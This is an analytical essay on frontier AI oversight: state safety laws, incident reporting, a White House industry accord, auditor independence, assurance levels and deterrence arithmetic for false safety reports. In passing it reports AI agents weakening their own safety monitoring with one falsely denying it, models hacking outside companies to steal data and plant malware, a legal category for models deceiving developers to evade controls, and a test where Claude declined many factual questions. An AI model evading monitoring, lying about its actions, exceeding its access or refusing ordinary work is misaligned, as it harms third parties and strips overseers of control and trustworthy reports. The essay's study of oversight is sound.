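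But the laws don't specify how likely such a catastrophe must be before a developer has to stop, and they don't let officials block a release because a test went badly. New York and Illinois do forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, and developers can file it without showing that the model is safe.

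### What developers must publish

The laws restrict a developer's control over what it publishes more than its choice of tests. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The developer can report that no outsiders were involved, but it can't lawfully omit the result of an assessment that its framework required.

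The duty doesn't clearly cover tests that a developer runs outside its framework. If it ran five tests and its framework called for only one, it might have to summarise only that one. The ban on materially false or misleading statements could still apply if the developer presented one passed test as its complete results. The ban could be powerful because a developer can't weaken it by rewriting its own policy, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

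A developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore tell that information is missing, but the developer decides what to redact.

The public has no right to see a risk assessment of a model that a company uses only internally. The developer sends the state a summary of any such assessment, normally every three months, and the state keeps it confidential. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state's new office must agree to the change.

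All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

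The Australian Medicare breach probably falls outside these definitions, since nothing made public suggests deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale. The incident in which OpenAI's agents weakened its safety monitoring might fall under the last one, especially since one agent falsely denied what it had done. But OpenAI would first have to decide whether the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Reporting many of the near misses that companies disclosed in 2026 could therefore remain voluntary.

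California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred, so it is harder for a company to delay reporting by keeping an internal investigation open.

The public won't see the individual reports either. California must start producing yearly summaries of them in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois by January 2029, with the information combined and anonymized. Because the laws cover so few large developers, officials may have to leave out much of the detail to hide which company was involved.

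Employees can also reveal information that a developer keeps private. If employees manage the risk of critical incidents, California and Illinois forbid developers to punish them for reporting serious dangers or violations to the authorities. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The laws' main protection doesn't cover staff in other jobs or disclosures to the press, though other whistleblower laws may.

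### A fine for breaking your own rule

The three states can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. This makes published promises more credible, because a company that breaks one now risks a fine as well as criticism. The fines may also help careful developers stand out, since a specific promise exposes them to a legal risk that a vague one avoids.

But the maximum fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest that counts as large, takes in $1 million in less than a day. Suppose keeping a promise would delay a release and cost the company $200 million. Even if it were sure to be fined $1 million, it would save $199 million by breaking the promise. The fine alone would therefore rarely justify a long delay, though the state could seek more if it found several violations, and the publicity of a lawsuit might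 cost the company more than the fine.

Raising the fine could lead developers to promise less in order to avoid it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a strict promise earns a developer public trust worth $5 million a year, and the developer sees a 10% chance of breaking it. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, so the promise is worth making. With a maximum fine of $100 million, the expected penalty could reach $10 million, and the developer would be better off deleting the promise.

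If the law itself required the precaution, a higher fine would give the developer more reason to take it, and the developer couldn't avoid the fine by weakening its own rules. Two companies that behaved the same way would also face the same penalty. When each company writes its own rules, one that promised more can be fined for conduct that is legal for a rival that promised less.

| | Penalty for breaking the company's own rule | Penalty for breaking a public rule |
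|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the standard | The company | The legislature or regulator |
| Effect of a higher fine | More reason to comply, but also to promise less | More reason to comply |
| Treatment of a company that promises little | Little risk of a fine | The same standard as everyone else |
| Main weakness | The standard can be vague or low | The standard can be mistaken or out of date |

The state laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, require certain reports and ban misleading statements, but they leave the thresholds and most precautions to the company. A company must have a framework and publicly justify any material change to it. These duties make it easier to notice when a company weakens its promises, but they don't forbid it from doing so.

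A developer has 30 days after making a material change to its framework to publish the change and its reasons. As the text is written, a company could weaken a promise, release a model under the new wording and tell the public weeks later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, requiring publication by the day a change takes effect.

Vague wording also makes a company's own rules harder to enforce, because the company can cite the ambiguity in its defence, as OpenAI did with its framework in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A company has less reason to write clearly if clear wording makes a violation easier to prove.

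### The audit that Illinois will require

From 2028, the Illinois law requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. According to Latham & Watkins, California's and New York's laws have no equivalent requirement. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider shift towards verification.

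The engrossed bill requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

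This gives the auditor access that an outside reader lacks, but the developer still pays the auditor. It also chooses the firm and can choose another one the next year. Even Gujarat's old scheme for pollution audits required auditors to renew their certificates and limited how long they could audit one plant. The Illinois bill has neither rule and doesn't provide for unannounced spot checks.

The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe any material departure from the law's requirements. But the developer still chooses the thresholds and tests in its framework, so if it follows a weak framework, the auditor can truthfully report that it complied.

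The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can request access, but the bill lets the developer make the same redactions in the version they see. Another clause allows for the possibility that officials hold an unredacted copy, but it doesn't clearly give them a right to one. If officials can't see what the developer removed, they will find it hard to judge whether the redactions were justified.

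### What Europe's rules add

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to look for and manage risks. Cooley groups parts of it with the California and New York laws, which generally make developers assess and disclose how they handle AI-related risks. The EU's code of practice covers outside testing and incident reporting in more detail, but it too leaves room for judgement, for example over what counts as "appropriate" access for evaluators. Its reporting deadlines are also poorly suited to cases such as OpenAI's wiki incident.

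The developer's own framework is also central in Europe, where OpenAI relies on the same one as in California. A company can therefore use much of the same internal system in both places, though the legal requirements differ.

### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" on the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

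1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all these teams and auditors and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

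The accord mainly adds this chain of reporting, which should bring bad news to directors who don't run the tests. At Boeing, the test pilot's alarming simulator result apparently never reached the FAA. A board committee with direct access to auditors might prevent a similar failure inside an AI company if the auditors learn of the problem and the directors are willing to act.

Each company keeps most of its control over the testing method and the limits. The four layers don't include a common test or a level of danger at which a company must stop, and the auditors report to the board rather than the public. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may later write some of the rules together.

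The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, even though the accord asks for outside auditors. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

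The accord mentions that future laws might turn these measures into legal duties. However, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Congress was also deadlocked. According to Duball, the Speaker of the House said advances in the technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete.

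A federal law could weaken the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and members of Congress have tried to block state AI laws. The states also let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires independent audits about as strict as the state's, so a voluntary accord with no detailed audit rules would seem not to qualify.

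### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The administration then set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October it had begun work under a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

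On 3 December, the White House published the first deadlines that the companies had agreed with the task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, but the December list names SpaceX instead.

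These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, such as whether a signatory has named an auditor by January. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the January deadline by signing a contract for an audit that takes years or covers very little.

Companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place, and they will write those standards themselves. Unless the auditors bring their own criteria, they may check each company against rules that it wrote after hiring them. The companies had only four weeks to choose auditors and few organisations have the necessary expertise, which could favour firms that already work with the developers.

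State law might make some of these promises enforceable. If a company wrote its audit commitment into its published framework, California could fine it for failing to follow that framework. A company that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit might break the ban on misleading statements. But the company chooses whether to put the promise in its framework, and the threat of a fine gives it some reason not to.

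### Who counts as an auditor?

The accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it was checking, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. A customer who saw only the favourable report could mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system.

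Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on qualifications could bring her company business and keep out less established competitors. The gap she describes is nevertheless real, and some of her proposals would burden firms like her own by requiring them to disclose commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews.

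The uncertainty affects even well-known evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies and doesn't claim to audit them. It could count as the accord's "external auditor or evaluator", but perhaps not as the auditor that companies promised in December to "hire". An accounting firm would more easily count as a hired auditor, but it might know much less about how a model could escape its controls.

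State legislators have begun to fill the gap. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California passed two measures in 2026 alongside its existing law. One calls for a state agency to bring together working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI. The other creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or carry out an AI audit. Virginia directed a legislative commission to study licensing. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on several of them, so it isn't a neutral judge of how well they will work. A register would show the public who is allowed to audit, but whether it makes auditors more independent will depend on the standards they must meet and who checks their work.

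## How could outside checking of AI developers be organised?

California's register will limit who may offer AI audits, but lawmakers and companies could still organise outside checking in very different ways. The main proposals differ in who sets the criteria, who chooses and pays the checker, and who can act on a bad finding, and a mistake in any of these can make the check useless.

| Design | Who sets the criteria | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who can act on a bad finding |
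|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited audits | A nonprofit oversight body, with government approval | Usually the developer at first; someone else must pay for the stricter audits | The oversight body can punish bad auditors; regulators, insurers and customers can put pressure on developers |
| Licensed private verifiers | The government, through licences, and the verifiers themselves | Not settled | Depends on the law |
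| An industry standards body | An organisation that the developers create | The same organisation, probably with its members' money | The organisation, as far as its members let it |
| Government testing | Lawmakers and an agency | The agency, which tests models itself or licenses others to do so | The agency, which can block a release or a training run |
| Tests by rivals | The rival | The developers, by mutual agreement | Nobody, though the rival can publish |

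### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how far readers can rely on it. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give rough estimates, made in January 2026, of what each would cost and when it might be possible.

| Level | Length | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests one system and reads some internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
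| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Repeats some of the developer's tests, interviews staff and reads decision records | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Monitors the company continuously and can examine anything | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
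| AAL-4, very high | Permanent | Uses several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word, while an AAL-2 auditor can catch a developer that has reported only its favourable results. A company could truthfully call either audit "independent", so readers need the AAL label to tell them apart.

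Auditors at the higher levels examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the developer. An auditor might find the flagship product well controlled but never see an internal model with wider permissions. A developer might also give a model a new tool a week after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the version in use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to expire when the conditions behind them change.

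They also propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. This would turn the economists' unravelling argument into a rule. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions, whereas Anthropic made the final decision on what METR could publish in November.

The levels are untested, and Brundage and colleagues call them preliminary sketches. Nobody has shown how many more errors an AAL-2 audit would catch than an AAL-1 audit. Several contributors to the proposal work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business if audits became compulsory.

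### Paying auditors and checking their work

Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-3 auditor must be paid by someone other than the company it audits, but they leave open who that should be. They wanted progress on alternatives to developer payment by the end of 2026. Under the White House timetable, however, each company is supposed to hire its own auditor by 31 December.

Money need not be the main obstacle to outside auditing. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a developer with $10 billion in revenue, more than enough for continuous auditing if the cost estimates are right. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000, about the price of an AAL-1 audit. But a levy wouldn't help much if developers still chose their auditors. In Italy, towns' audits changed when a random draw replaced the mayor's choice of auditor, even though fees stayed the same.

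The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that inspects American accounting firms. This nonprofit would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them, and fine them or remove their accreditation if they did bad work. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and check whether the conclusions matched. The government would have the final say on the standards, but the nonprofit could pay higher salaries than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

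An oversight body can become too friendly with the industry it oversees. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues would give many board seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, and let several governments appoint and remove members. Setting up such a body would probably take new laws in several countries. Until then, governments could refuse to buy AI for uses such as health and defence unless the developer had passed an audit. That would put little pressure on a developer that doesn't sell to governments.

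### Licensed private verifiers

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) bases its case for outside verification on the hacking incidents that developers disclosed last summer. After OpenAI reported an attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. In one case the models stole data, and in another they planted malware. The public knows about these cases only because the companies chose to disclose them.

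Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, support a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act. It would create licensed Independent Verification Organizations, made up of technical experts from outside the AI companies, to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. This is a stricter test than the one in Illinois, where an auditor can approve a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework.

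Freedman and Hadfield hope that verification will become a market, with insurers using the results to price the risk of a disaster. But they don't explain who would pay the verifiers or what would happen to a developer that failed. Bond issuers' experience with rating agencies suggests that if developers could choose among competing verifiers, the most lenient might win the most business. A verifier that could lose its licence would have a reason to avoid being lenient, but only if somebody inspected its work.

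A federal AI bill includes compulsory outside reviews, which OpenAI supports (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Its sponsors in July included two Republicans and a Democrat. The bill would set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and its requirements vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Germer (2026), a critic in the accounting press, calls the bill a meaningful step in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, but warns that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and the verification is truly independent.

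The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that this could revive legislation, though the White House may resist it.

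### A brokers' regulator for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an equivalent for AI that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, according to Constantin (2026), *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

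On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned to create the body themselves. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information).

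A voluntary body like this could start work without waiting for Congress, and the companies could supply experts and money. But it would lack compulsory membership and a public regulator above it, two of the things that make FINRA effective. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker can't simply leave after a bad inspection. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. The AI body's largest members would also probably have the most influence over its rules.

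Some companies may never join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed out, the body could do little about Meta's models, and its members might hesitate to accept delays that Meta could avoid. American nuclear operators overcame a similar problem partly because a government regulator could close any plant, including one that refused to cooperate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that such design choices will decide whether a FINRA-style regulator works.

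### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei would give the government much more power. In June 2026 Amodei argued that regulators should treat frontier models like airliners and block or reverse their release if they aren't safe enough. In November, Amodei set out five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe what they would involve:

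1. Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would check whether safety practices work as the company describes.
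4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.
5. An agency could stop a model that reached a set level of ability without safeguards to match.

This is the only design compared here that would clearly let a public authority stop a model before it is built. It would therefore cover models that a company never releases, which outsiders find hardest to check. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day. They called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, but Parekh points out that their proposal included no role for government and no means of enforcement.

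David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's argument that the requirements are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb but the makers of small custom models can't. A $1 million audit would equal 0.2% of a large developer's $500 million revenue, but 20% of a start-up's $5 million.

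The objection is much weaker if the law exempts small developers whose models pose little danger. In a June policy paper, Anthropic (2026) proposes covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to bring in very large developers. A start-up that makes a customer-service model would then face no audit. If a small company with a dangerous model struggled to pay for its audit, a levy on the largest developers could cover the cost.

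The timing of Amodei's call for a slowdown is another reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he made it. Rules that slow everybody may help whoever is ahead. But Amodei's plan would let an agency stop Anthropic's own training runs, leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and leave companies open to lawsuits even if they obeyed the rules. A company seeking protection from competition or the courts would be unlikely to ask for all this. The risk of capture would come later, when officials who depend on the industry for expertise set the ability levels that trigger a block.

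An agency with this much power could also abuse it, for example by using safety rules to punish a company the government dislikes. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. This would give companies some protection, but it would depend on clear criteria, which AI testing still lacks.

### Letting rivals test each other

Competing developers could test each other's frontier models, since they have the expertise and a strong incentive to look for faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual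 accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

Anthropic criticised OpenAI's models in the exercise, but it also reported that two of them, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better. That finding is especially credible because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. But both companies tested models that were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their release.

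In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that AI companies routinely test each other's models before release. According to Rubio-Licht, he named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Testing unreleased models would be more useful than testing released ones, but it would also show competitors what a company was about to launch. A rival could exaggerate a danger to delay the launch. Two companies that regularly tested each other might also be lenient, since each would expect to be tested in turn.

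A random draw could make such deals harder. If six developers each tested one other company, and no two tested each other, a lenient tester could not expect the company it tested to return the favour directly. Publishing the method would let others check an alarming result. Rivals would still share an interest in protecting the industry's reputation, so their tests would be useful alongside independent ones but a poor replacement for them.

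### Registering a test before running it

Any of these designs could include pre-registration, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI audits. Reuel and colleagues also include it in their framework for reporting AI tests, but they leave it to separate registries because a published score usually doesn't show what the tester planned.

The record for a dangerous-ability test would need to specify the model version, tools, attempts, budget, pass mark and the result that would change the developer's conclusion. A developer could keep sensitive details private by publishing only a *hash*, a short code computed from the record that would no longer match if anyone altered the record later. After the release, an auditor could read the original record and check whether the developer had followed it.

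A developer could still cheat by running a test in an afternoon and registering it the next day, much as many medical researchers register their trials late. An auditor would therefore need the computing logs to check that every test was registered before it started.

Registration suits tests with a clear question better than open-ended attempts to find unexpected dangers. A red team that had to list every attack in advance could not try the ones it thought of during testing. Developers should still report what they find in open-ended testing, but label it as exploratory, and register a follow-up test if they want to use the result to support a safety claim.

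### When does a false report pay?

Outside checking deters lying only if a liar expects to lose more than the lie would gain. For a company that cares only about money, a false report pays when

gain > chance of detection × (fine + other losses)

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by hiding a bad result and avoiding a delay. The chance of being caught is 20%, and the fine is $1 million. Honesty is the better financial choice only if being caught would cost the developer more than $250 million ($50 million ÷ 0.2). Other losses, such as lost customers and lawsuits, would therefore have to exceed $249 million.

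| Chance of detection | Other losses needed with a $1 million fine | Other losses needed with a $3 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $499 million | $497 million |
| 20% | $249 million | $247 million |
| 40% | $124 million | $122 million |
| 80% | $61.5 million | $59.5 million |

Tripling the fine barely matters here, while doubling the chance of detection halves the total loss needed to deter a violation. Better auditing would therefore deter violations more than a modest increase in the fines that state laws allow.

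A false report counts as detected here only if the developer faces consequences for it. If auditors catch half of all false reports but only two in five of their findings are acted on, the effective chance of detection is 20%. If a regulator acted on every finding, the chance would be 50%, and the other losses needed to deter a false report would fall to $99 million. A regulator that could suspend a model would also raise the cost of being caught. If a suspension cost the developer $300 million, a 20% chance of it would be an expected loss of $60 million, which is more than the $50 million gain.

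These figures are invented, and they concern deliberate lies. Penalties are less effective when a developer honestly believes the results of its own weak test. They may even discourage it from looking closely, so auditors also need the power to run better tests themselves.

### Can outside checking work in practice?

The most serious practical objection is the shortage of experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months, or 24 person-months. Two reviews of that size a year at each of five developers would occupy 20 people full-time. If each review needed four such teams to cover biology, cybersecurity, the model's own behaviour and company governance, the total would be 80. The existing workforce could probably manage that, but reviewing a dozen developers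 would take almost 200 people.

Freedman and Hadfield are more optimistic because cybersecurity and accounting firms also have relevant skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers and letting people without full accreditation do limited technical work under a lead auditor. A government agency could do the checking instead. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that government testing could be faster to set up than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. But governments have staffing problems too. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a blog post by a former White House staff member, says that much of CAISI's staff was reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

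Leaks are a real danger, since thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Companies considering a merger handle a similar problem by letting a small, separate team read each other's secrets in a secure room. AI auditors can work the same way on the developer's premises. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the test questions, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Auditors can also plant unusual text in their questions, which may later help them detect whether a developer has trained a model on those questions.

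Checks before release can also cause delay. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, with a deadline to limit delay. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer can release the model, and CAISI can't block the release even if it finishes on time. An understaffed agency would check very little before the deadline, but without one it might hold up a safe model for months. Auditors could save time by reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year and then, before each release, examining only what had changed. Embedded evaluators could start earlier, while the developer was still training the model.

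An audit can also become a formality. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without measurement standards, a way to report failures to the people affected, and a rule that makes companies fix the problems testers find. Auditors should be free to choose their own tests and widen an investigation when something looks wrong, since a developer that knows all the tests in advance can prepare for them. This freedom makes companies harder to compare, so auditors would still need to run some of the same tests on every company.

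Fixed standards soon fall behind the models, because they often take years to revise while AI can change in months. Brundage and colleagues propose putting lasting goals in the standards and letting the detailed methods change. For example, a standard could require auditors to test safeguards against the strongest attack that a skilled criminal could plausibly make, and separate guidance could name the current tools and budgets. But broad goals leave room for lenient auditors, whom companies would have an incentive to seek out, so somebody needs to repeat the auditors' work more often when the standard is looser.
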